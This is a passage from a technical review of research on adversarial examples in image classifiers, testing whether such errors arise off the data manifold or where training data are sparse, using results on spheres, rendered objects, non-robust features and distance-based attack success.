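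For each adversarial example x̃, they searched the six numbers for the closest image π(x̃) that the program could draw. The search nearly always ended at the original image x, which means that

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖ ≈ ‖x̃ − x‖

If the attack had moved the image partly along the surface, the closest drawable image would have moved too, so the attack must have left the surface at nearly a right angle. No program generates EMNIST's handwritten characters, so for that dataset the researchers approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through the image and 50 neighbouring training images. They got the same result and concluded that adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution, not just low probability.

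Random noise would pass this test almost as well. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has on average only k/d of its squared length along a given flat surface of k dimensions. For 50 dimensions out of 784 this is 6.4%, so noise would move an image off the surface by about 97% of the noise's length. For a six-dimensional surface the figure is 99.6%. Nearly any change not designed to follow the manifold therefore moves an image away from it at close to a right angle.

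A better test compares the directions of attacks with random directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to separate two concentric circles embedded in spaces of increasing dimension. The codimension is the dimension of the space minus that of the manifold, so a circle, which is one-dimensional, has codimension 1 in a plane. They recorded how many FGSM perturbations pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The last column of the table gives the share of random directions that would do so, which follows from the geometry of a sphere.

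| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In the plane, attacks point away from the circle far more often than chance would explain, so the network is weaker in that direction. At codimension 500, a random direction is even more likely than an attack to be nearly perpendicular to the data manifold. CIFAR-10 images vary in roughly 20 ways within a class and have 3,072 colour values, so their codimension is about 3,050. Showing that an adversarial photograph is off the manifold therefore does little to explain why it fools the classifier.

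### Why the data constrain some directions so weakly

Two training examples are enough to show how a classifier can be right about all its data and still have a boundary very close to them. Let (−1, 0) belong to the negative class and (1, 0) to the positive class, and let the classifier be sign(x + 10y). Its scores for the two points are −1 and 1, so both answers are correct. The boundary is the line x + 10y = 0, and its distance from (1, 0) is

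|1 + 10·0| / √(1² + 10²) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10

The distance from (−1, 0) is the same. The closest boundary point to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10), almost directly below it. The classifier sign(x) gives the same answers on the data, but its boundary is at distance 1, about ten times as far away.

Both training examples have y = 0, so the weight on y has no effect on the training loss. If the developer trains the classifier by following the gradient of the loss alone, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The y component of those inputs is 0, so a weight on y that starts at 10 stays at 10. Another thousand examples on the line y = 0 would make the data much denser but would not change this weight.

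The same picture explains why random noise does so little harm. An attack moves straight towards the boundary, while a random step in d dimensions typically moves only 1/√d of its length in any one direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step must be about 55 times as long as an attack step to get as far towards the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and worked out the general case for linear classifiers. If the data don't vary at all along some direction, tilting the boundary along it multiplies every score by the same positive number, so every training and test image keeps its class. If the data vary slightly along it, a few images change class. For normally distributed data with a millionth as much variance in the tilting direction as in the other, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the assigned class for only 0.2% of the data.

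Whether training produces such a tilt depends on the method. Tanay and Griffin trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier never tilted along directions in which the digits didn't vary at all. In the two-point example, the penalty would also push the useless weight on y to zero. But when Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty, their classifier tilted along directions in which the digits varied a little, because this let it fit the last few difficult training images. It then made more errors on new digits, and smaller changes could fool it.

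One variant first rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, which greatly magnified rounding errors in the unused directions. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ in size, even random ones, altered its answers.

Tanay and Griffin offered tilting only as a hypothesis for deep networks, whose boundaries are curved. Stutz and colleagues give an argument that covers these networks too. Suppose training has brought the expected loss g to the same low value everywhere on the manifold near an image x. A small step t along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so

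⟨∇g(x), t⟩ = 0

for every direction t along the manifold. The gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves at a right angle. The argument gives the direction of the attack but not the size of the gradient, so it doesn't show that a small step is enough to cause an error. It also assumes a perfectly flat loss on the manifold, which a network with ordinary test errors doesn't have.

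More recent measurements suggest that deep networks constrain these directions very loosely. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, and found that it was orders of magnitude higher than the dimension of the natural images in that class. This held for ResNets on CIFAR-10, CLIP (a model trained on images with captions) and networks trained on ImageNet. A network's "cat" region therefore extends in many directions in which real photographs of cats don't vary, and it can pass close to photographs of trucks. The researchers used a toy model to connect this mismatch in dimension to adversarial examples.

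### A classifier that is robust where it has no data

The region beside the manifold contains no training examples for any classifier, but some classifiers handle it well. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. They assume that each class has its own manifold and that the manifolds don't touch. Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes, and let the perturbation budget ε be smaller than r. Suppose that every point on the manifold has a training example within distance δ. The nearest-neighbour classifier is then right about every altered input within the budget (apart from exact ties) if

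δ ≤ 2(r − ε)

The proof compares two distances. An altered input is at most ε from its starting point, which is within δ of a training example of the right class, so the altered input is at most ε + δ from that example. Every other class is at least 2r from the starting point, so it is at least 2r − ε from the altered input. The example of the right class is closer whenever ε + δ is less than 2r − ε, which rearranges to the condition above.

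The condition doesn't involve the dimension of the surrounding space. Moving an input off the manifold at a right angle takes it away from all nearby training examples, whatever their class, so the closest one tends to remain the closest. In the two-point example, the nearest-neighbour boundary is the line x = 0, so changing y can't change the predicted class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a simple model of adversarial training, a learner that is right within distance r of each training example but may give any answer elsewhere. To resist perturbations of size up to ε, this learner needs a training example within r − ε of every point on the data manifold. The nearest-neighbour classifier works with examples twice as far away. They proved that when the data lie on two parallel flat sheets of k dimensions, the learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times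 as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or at least 1,024 times as many when k = 20.

The learner needs so many because balls around the training examples fill very little of the space beside the manifold. The share of that space that n balls of radius ε can cover is at most

[ π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) ] · n · εᵏ / V

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Take a square sheet of side 20 with 225 examples on a grid, so that every point of the sheet is within 1 of an example. Balls of radius 1 cover the whole sheet. In a space of 500 dimensions, however, they cover at most 0.7% of the volume that lies within 1 of it.

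A real network's outputs outside these balls aren't arbitrary, so the model is a worst case. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also trained real networks on two such sheets, placed a distance of 2 apart. After adversarial training on 450 examples, attacks smaller than 1 could still succeed, and the change they needed shrank as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 examples helped, but the network was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 examples, which made no errors on the attacks they tried.

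The guarantee is hard to use for photographs because few datasets are likely to meet its condition. With the regular grid used in the proofs, covering a 20-dimensional cube of side 1 to within half a unit takes about ten trillion (20¹⁰) examples, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class. Even on handwritten digits, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded, although the altered digits began to look like the class the classifier assigned them. The nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on alterations of 0.5 per pixel that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but that attack had targeted the network.

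The theorem still counts against the simplest reading of claim (a). The region without training data is the same for both kinds of classifier, and whether each one makes errors there depends on how it extrapolates from the data.

### Following altered images with a diffusion model

Recent work has used diffusion models to study where altered images lie. In purification, a diffusion model adds noise to a possibly altered image and then removes the noise, and a classifier labels the result. This makes classifiers harder to fool, and a common explanation is that the diffusion model returns the image to the manifold, close to the original image.

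Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 with alterations of up to 8/255. Purification made the adversarial images more like clean ones as a group, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the embeddings of two collections of images. But it moved individual images further from their originals. With one standard version of the procedure, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. The versions that brought the two collections closest together also weren't consistently the most robust.

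Robustness depended more on how much purification shrank the differences between altered versions of the same image. With the diffusion model's random numbers held fixed, purification moved a cloud of altered versions to a new place and shrank its radius from 1.00 to 0.24. In effect, the classifier then faced an attack with a smaller budget. Liu and Wei used this contraction and the classifier's usual tolerance for changes to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0% for purification with fixed random numbers, and they measured 23.7%.

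Their mathematical analysis suggests that purification mostly shrinks changes off the manifold and preserves changes along it. If so, much of the harm in an adversarial perturbation must come from its off-manifold part, as claim (a) predicts. But the evidence is indirect, because they checked the analysis by following random perturbations, not adversarial ones, through the diffusion model.

Another of their experiments tests whether leaving the manifold is enough to fool the classifier. For each of 1,000 test images, they found an adversarial direction and mixed it in varying proportions with 100 random directions, keeping the total change the same length. The classifier's accuracy stayed high for mostly random mixtures, then dropped sharply as the adversarial share grew. At the average steepness, raising that share by about 0.11 lowered accuracy from 75% to 25%. Given the codimension of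 CIFAR-10, almost all these mixtures must leave the manifold by nearly the same distance, so their direction, not their distance, can explain why only some of them fool the classifier.

Liu and Wei infer that the errors around an image fill a large, continuous region centred on the adversarial direction. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues, who had rejected the idea that these errors lie in scattered pockets.

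### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also designed attacks that can't leave the manifold. These attacks change a generator's inputs rather than the image's pixels. On FONTS, the inputs are the shift, shear, scale and rotation. On other datasets, the generator is a generative model trained on a single class. A result counts as an in-distribution adversarial example only if the image's original class is still the most probable one under the data distribution. Such examples exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They look like natural variations, such as an 8 with its tail removed.

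The researchers argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as generalisation. The data distribution could have produced the altered image, so a mistake on it is an ordinary test error on an image that the test set happened not to include. To check this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The link was weaker for images of clothing, where the generative model matched the data less well.

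More training data hardly changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, just as extra points on the line y = 0 don't move the tilted boundary. Adversarial training was the exception because it puts altered images into the training set. Those images make the task harder, and networks trained on them needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images. Training on in-distribution adversarial examples, by contrast, improved accuracy, especially when there were few training images.

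Generalisation and on-manifold robustness are different quantities, even if they rise together. Like the toy classifier that is wrong only about fractions, a classifier with low test error may still make errors close to most test images, even on the manifold.

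## Can a classifier be fooled where training data are plentiful?

The distribution behind photographs is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an altered photograph still lies where training data are plentiful. Several groups have therefore chosen the distribution themselves, and they found in-distribution adversarial examples close to most of the inputs they tried.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

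Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each input is drawn uniformly at random from one of the spheres, so no part of a class is rarer than any other, and the classifier must tell which sphere the input is on.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, one for each class, made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack then moved points in the direction that raised the loss, returning them to their original sphere after every step so that they kept their true class and stayed within the distribution. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the outer sphere is 0.3 away. In a random sample of 10,000 points on the inner sphere,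 the two closest were 1.25 apart.

Distance from the training examples doesn't distinguish these errors from correctly classified points. In 500 dimensions, even the nearest of the roughly 25 million training examples on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 away from a new point. Every test point is therefore far from all the training data, yet the network classifies practically all of them correctly.

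The errors are close to everything because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, whatever the classifier, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error can be at most roughly

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ.

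Errors are farthest from the other points on the sphere when they form a cap around a single pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator, about 1.27 away from a point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface must then begin at a height of about 0.10, and the average distance to it is also about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. At 1 in 10 million, the average distance can still be at most 0.23.

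Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to this limit. Claim (a) is therefore false on the spheres, because the errors lie where the density is exactly as high as around correctly classified points. The errors are close to most points because any error region of that size would be.

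The amount of data still matters. One of the three designs always draws an ellipsoid as its boundary:

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It separates the spheres perfectly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of new points, training put every coefficient in that range, and no adversarial examples remained. With a million points, most of the coefficients were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A typical point has about the same zᵢ² on every axis, so only the average of the coefficients matters, and the wrong ones cancel out. An attack can move the point towards the axes with wrong coefficients.

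Gilmer and colleagues also started training this network from a perfect solution. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. More confident answers on typical points lower the loss, and the rare points that the network misclassifies add almost nothing to the average.

The geometric limit on robustness doesn't explain why classifiers are vulnerable on real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a classifier of about the same accuracy to be about five times as robust. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real image classes are too localised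 to meet the assumptions of the general theorems behind such limits, although vulnerability still rises with image resolution.

### Errors right beside training examples

In another experiment with spheres, the positions of the training examples gave the exact locations of errors. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a very wide network on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points from spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The moved points have the same distribution as the training set, because the data are uniform on both spheres. The network misclassified all of them, although its error rate on random test points was low and fell as the training set grew.

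Each of these errors is only 0.1 from a training example, far closer than a random test point would be, so a lack of nearby training data doesn't explain them. The network fails because the nearby example belongs to the other class and the decision boundary bends too widely around it.

In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) traced the effect to the network's bias, a constant added to its output. They proved for infinitely wide networks that moving a point along the line through it and the origin multiplies the output by the ratio of the radii and adds a term that depends on the bias. If that term is too small, the output keeps its sign, and the moved training point gets the class of the original. The effect disappears with a larger bias or enough training data, and they doubt that it carries over directly to other datasets.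 It is best read as a counterexample showing that a network can be accurate on its distribution and still be wrong at predictable places right next to its data.

Some methods are robust on the spheres and others are weak, as with the parallel sheets of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2 ≈ 1.41. Two random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, while two on the outer sphere, with radius 1.3, are about 1.84 apart. The inner points therefore form one tightly linked group and the outer points stay isolated, even under attack and with a modest number of examples. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which does well when examples cover the manifold densely, would fail here because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to inner examples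 (about 1.64 away) than to other outer ones.

### Rendered objects with known camera and light

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) also used a known distribution, but with images of objects, which are closer to photographs than spheres are. They rendered about 0.5 million images from 40 three-dimensional models in each of 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera (its position, the point it looks at, its tilt and its field of view) and 11 describe each of one to four lights. The researchers drew all of these at random from fixed ranges, mostly uniformly, so the training data covered unusual viewpoints as thoroughly as familiar ones. They gave every object the same plain material and every image the same background, so that a classifier could not use either to identify the category.

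Their attack, CMA-Search, changes the camera or the lights instead of editing pixels directly. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly, draws a batch of slightly different camera or light settings, renders them and runs the network on the resulting images. It then centres the next batch on the settings that most lowered the network's confidence in the right class. The search ends at the first error or after 15 rounds. It accepts only settings within the training ranges, so any misclassified image it finds could have come from the training distribution.

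For a ResNet18, the search found an error from 71% of starting images by changing the camera and from 42% by changing the lights. The average change was 1.83% of the range for the camera and 6.52% for the lights. The table lists all seven networks in order of accuracy on new images of the training objects.

| Network | Accuracy | Camera: success rate | Camera: mean change | Lights: success rate | Lights: mean change |
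|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Truly Shift Invariant | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| Anti-Aliased | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |

According to the accuracy column, these networks get between 18% and 42% of ordinary images wrong, so it isn't very surprising that a search finds an error near a correct image. With an error rate of 25%, five images drawn independently would include at least one error 76% of the time. As accuracy rises across the seven networks, the success rate of the camera search falls almost in step, from about 85% to 45%. Much of what the search measures may therefore be ordinary test error, which is consistent with Stutz and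 colleagues' argument about attacks on the manifold.

An average change of under 2% in the camera parameters is enough to turn a correct answer into an error, so right and wrong answers are finely mixed. Neighbouring images aren't independent draws, so the errors could have filled a few large regions, such as all views from below, but then most correct images would be far from any error. Madan and colleagues plotted the errors by camera position, viewing direction, tilt and field of view, and found no clear pattern. People, by contrast, find upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints harder to recognise.

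This largely refutes claim (a) for these networks, because they fail throughout a range that the training data covered evenly. It doesn't show what happens when coverage is uneven. Unlike people, who have seen few upside-down chairs, these networks had seen as many upside-down chairs as upright ones, so we would expect their errors to be spread evenly even if errors followed coverage.

Madan and colleagues tried the same approach on ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates new views from a single picture. They found small changes of perspective that fooled both a ResNet18 and CLIP. They describe the generated images as only approximately in-distribution.

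### Flat density can still leave gaps

The same paper has a simpler experiment without the problem of low accuracy. Each input is a list of numbers, drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 in one class and from 20 to 40 in the other, so any single number identifies the class. Almost all the networks the researchers attacked were more than 99% accurate, but the search still found in-distribution errors from nearly every starting point until the training set became very large. Robustness took almost 100 times as many training examples in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million examples weren't enough.

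The published search does not limit the size of the perturbation here. It can run for up to 1,500 rounds, and the average distance to the errors it finds grows with the size of the training set. A success rate near 100% therefore means the search can reach an error inside the distribution from almost any starting point, but it does not show that a tiny change is enough.

Plots of the surroundings showed the errors in a continuous band at the edge of a class's range, next to the boundary with the other class. The probability density there is the same as in the middle of the range, but the corner facing the other class holds very little probability in total. In 20 dimensions, the chance that all 20 numbers fall in the top quarter of their range is 4⁻²⁰, or about one in a trillion, so a training set of 10 million will almost certainly contain no such point. According to Madan and colleagues,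 the errors occur because a finite sample hardly ever includes points close to the true boundary, so the network misplaces it.

Claim (a), which is about density, fails again, but a similar claim holds. The errors lie where the training set has few or no examples, even though the distribution is no less dense there. A density model would give that corner the same score as the centre, so it couldn't find the errors.

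The same training examples can produce a robust network or a weak one, depending on the network's random initial weights. Madan and colleagues took a robust network trained on 100,000 examples in 20 dimensions and changed one source of randomness at a time. When they repeated the search for errors, it succeeded from 14% of starting points. The success rate was 22% for networks retrained with the examples in a different random order, 8% for networks trained on a newly drawn training set, and 99% for networks trained on the original set from different initial weights. In 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 left the success rate at 100%.

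### Useful patterns that people do not see

In all these cases the classifier has made a mistake about its distribution. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples come from something the classifier has learned correctly. They call any number computed from an input a feature. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the class on average:

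E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst alteration within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a fixed pattern, too faint to see, raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.01, depending on the class, and each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A classifier that adds up the values, with signs matching the pattern, gets a signal of 30.7 against noise of 11.1 and is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 ≈ 0.031 can reverse the pattern completely. More training data would only reinforce the classifier's use of the pattern, because the pattern does predict the class and is in every training image.

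To test whether real images have such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. They took a training image, say of a dog, picked another class at random, say cat, and altered the image until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. For CIFAR-10, the alteration had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, an average of about 2 steps in 255 per value. They labelled the result "cat", although a person still sees a dog. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

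In a second version, the new class was always the next one in the list, so all images labelled "cat" showed the same wrong animal. A network that relied on visible features would therefore learn the wrong answers and do worse than chance on the unaltered test images. The table gives accuracy on those images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine kinds of animal.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
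|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network was trained only on images whose labels a person would reject, so its ability to recognize real cats must have come from the alterations. If the attack had merely pushed images into unusual regions where the first network happened to fail, training on the altered images would not have helped the new network classify ordinary ones. A little visible information could have leaked into the labels in the first version of the experiment, but in the second, such a leak would have lowered the accuracy.

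In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-class version of the experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on unaltered tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded slides. Non-robust features therefore help a network classify images from the training distribution but can mislead it on others.

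These experiments separate two parts of claim (a). An altered image combines the shape of a dog with the faint pattern of a cat, and ordinary images rarely contain that combination, so its density may well be low, which fits the likelihoods that Song and colleagues measured. But the classifier fails because it applies a rule that thousands of ordinary images support, not because it had too few examples to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues also explain differently why some alterations fool several networks, attributing this to shared features rather than to the shared gaps in the data that Song and colleagues blamed. In support, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from one network's altered images were also fooled most often by those alterations.

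They also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images, keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images gave 21.85% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training. The training data therefore affects robustness, but much less than the training method does.

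### When useful patterns mislead on unaltered images

If classifiers rely on faint patterns, some ordinary images should by chance carry the pattern of the wrong class. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such images among 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong and an adversarially trained one right on 2,140 of them, while the ordinary network was right and the other wrong on 5,002. Removing the finest detail corrected the ordinary network on up to 31.8% of the 2,140. Some improvement is expected, because the network started out wrong on all of these images and no change could lower its accuracy. But adding the fine detail to other images rarely caused the same mistake, so the detail misleads the network only in its original image.

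Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the group and added 873 new ones. A crop that small should hardly change how well the training data cover an image, so coverage is unlikely to explain these changes. The groups for different network designs also overlapped little, usually sharing less than 15% of their combined images. One network's failures would therefore be a poor guide to another's, even if both were trained on the same photographs.

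### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples use real features, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what proportion do. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a quirk of one network without changing the image's features.

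To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more networks with the same design and training method as the attacked one but different initial weights. They measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average class probabilities for the image, then divided this by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' probabilities about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that it hardly changes them, so the example is a bug.

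The score depends on the assumption that whatever networks with different initial weights have in common comes from features of the data. Shared gaps in the data could also produce agreement, so Crawford and colleagues checked the assumption by repeating the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples again learned to classify real images, with accuracies of 62.0% for random classes and 33.4% for the next class. They then deliberately made examples that fooled the first network but not the other four. Training on those gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. These examples were also fragile. After the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the attacked network classified 85.7% of them correctly again, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

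The table shows how the share of bugs among successful attacks on CIFAR-10 depends on the budget, counting scores below 0.10 as bugs.

| Network | Budget ε | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
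| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a small budget, an attack on the ordinary network mostly finds bugs. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, it almost always changes features that the other networks use too. The bugs may still be there, since an attack with a larger budget may change the shared features because that is more effective. In the adversarially trained network, bugs still account for more than a third of successful attacks at 8/255.

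The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features harder to alter. The average change needed to alter them stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 for an adversarially trained network.

Claim (a) is most likely to be right about the cause of bugs. Networks trained on the same images give different answers at these points, as one would expect if the data don't determine the answer and it depends on the initial weights. Crawford and colleagues didn't measure density there, so this is a conjecture. If it is correct, scarcity explains few of an ordinary network's failures at 8/255 and possibly many of a robust network's. Even then, a map of the training data could at most show where bugs are possible.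 Finding the bugs in a particular network would still require attacking it.

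## Are inputs far from the training data easier to attack?

Claim (b) is that starting inputs farther from the training data are easier to attack. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 attacked adversarially trained networks and sorted the results by the starting image's distance from the training set. They found that more distant images were easier to attack, but their other experiments make it doubtful that this distance is a reliable guide to weakness.

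### Attack success by distance

The test needs networks on which attacks sometimes fail. Zhang and colleagues used robust networks published by Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained their own for Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, the same as in training.

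They used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimizes the largest change to any pixel. To guard against misleading gradients, they started the search both from a copy of the image with random noise and from a uniform grey image. They grouped the images by their average distance to the five nearest training images in an embedding and calculated the attack success rate for each group.

On all three datasets, attack success rates tended to rise with distance from the training data, and most of the successful attacks started from images in the farther part of the range. The trend was similar whether the embedding came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network. It also appeared on German traffic signs and on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a certified defence, a method that comes with a proof of robustness on the training examples.

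The result is consistent, but its strength is unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a strong correlation but show it only in bar charts, without a coefficient, and some of the farthest groups had too few images to calculate a success rate. The charts therefore don't show how well distance would predict whether an attack on a single image would succeed.

### A comparison of three datasets

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the datasets with the largest gap between training and test images are the hardest to defend. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

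D = ∫ p_train(x) · log [ p_train(x) / p_test(x) ] dx

They estimated both densities from t-SNE maps of the embeddings, computed the divergence for each class, and averaged the results. The table also gives the average distance from a test image to the training set, adjusted so that datasets with different embeddings can be compared.

| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, adversarially trained embedding | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
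| Divergence, ordinary embedding | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Average adjusted distance | 0.4233 | 0.3993 | 0.6715 |
| Perturbation budget | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Attack success rate | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |

The divergence ranks the datasets in the same order as the attack success rate. But three datasets can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would give the same order one time in six. The adjusted distance gives a different order, with Fashion-MNIST farther from its training data than MNIST.

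The budgets also differ, so the success rates don't measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST because training with a larger budget made the network much less accurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained a Fashion-MNIST network with the settings they had used for MNIST, apparently including the budget of 0.3. Its robust accuracy was 65.3%, compared with the 89.3% they cite for MNIST. So at equal budgets, Fashion-MNIST is probably harder to defend than MNIST, and the order in the table would change.

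The meaning of the divergence is also unclear. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so the true divergence between their distributions should be close to zero. The estimate is four times as large with the adversarially trained network's embedding as with the ordinary network's. Some of the estimated divergence may therefore come from the network, which has fitted its training images closely and may embed them differently from images it was not trained on.

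### Far from the data, or close to another class?

Within a single dataset, the trend could arise even if the network had all the data it needed. Suppose inputs are single numbers and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier has its boundary at 0. Let the attacker move an input by up to 0.5, and compare three inputs from the positive class:

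| Input | Density | Can the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.027 | No |

The input at 0.3 has a low density and is easy to attack because it is close to the other class. More training data wouldn't help, because the boundary is already in the best place. The input at 4 has an even lower density but is safe, because it lies on the side away from the other class. If most of the images in a dataset that are far from the training data lie between classes, as an image of a 4 that resembles a 9 does, attacks will succeed more often as distance increases, even though sparse data cause none of the errors.

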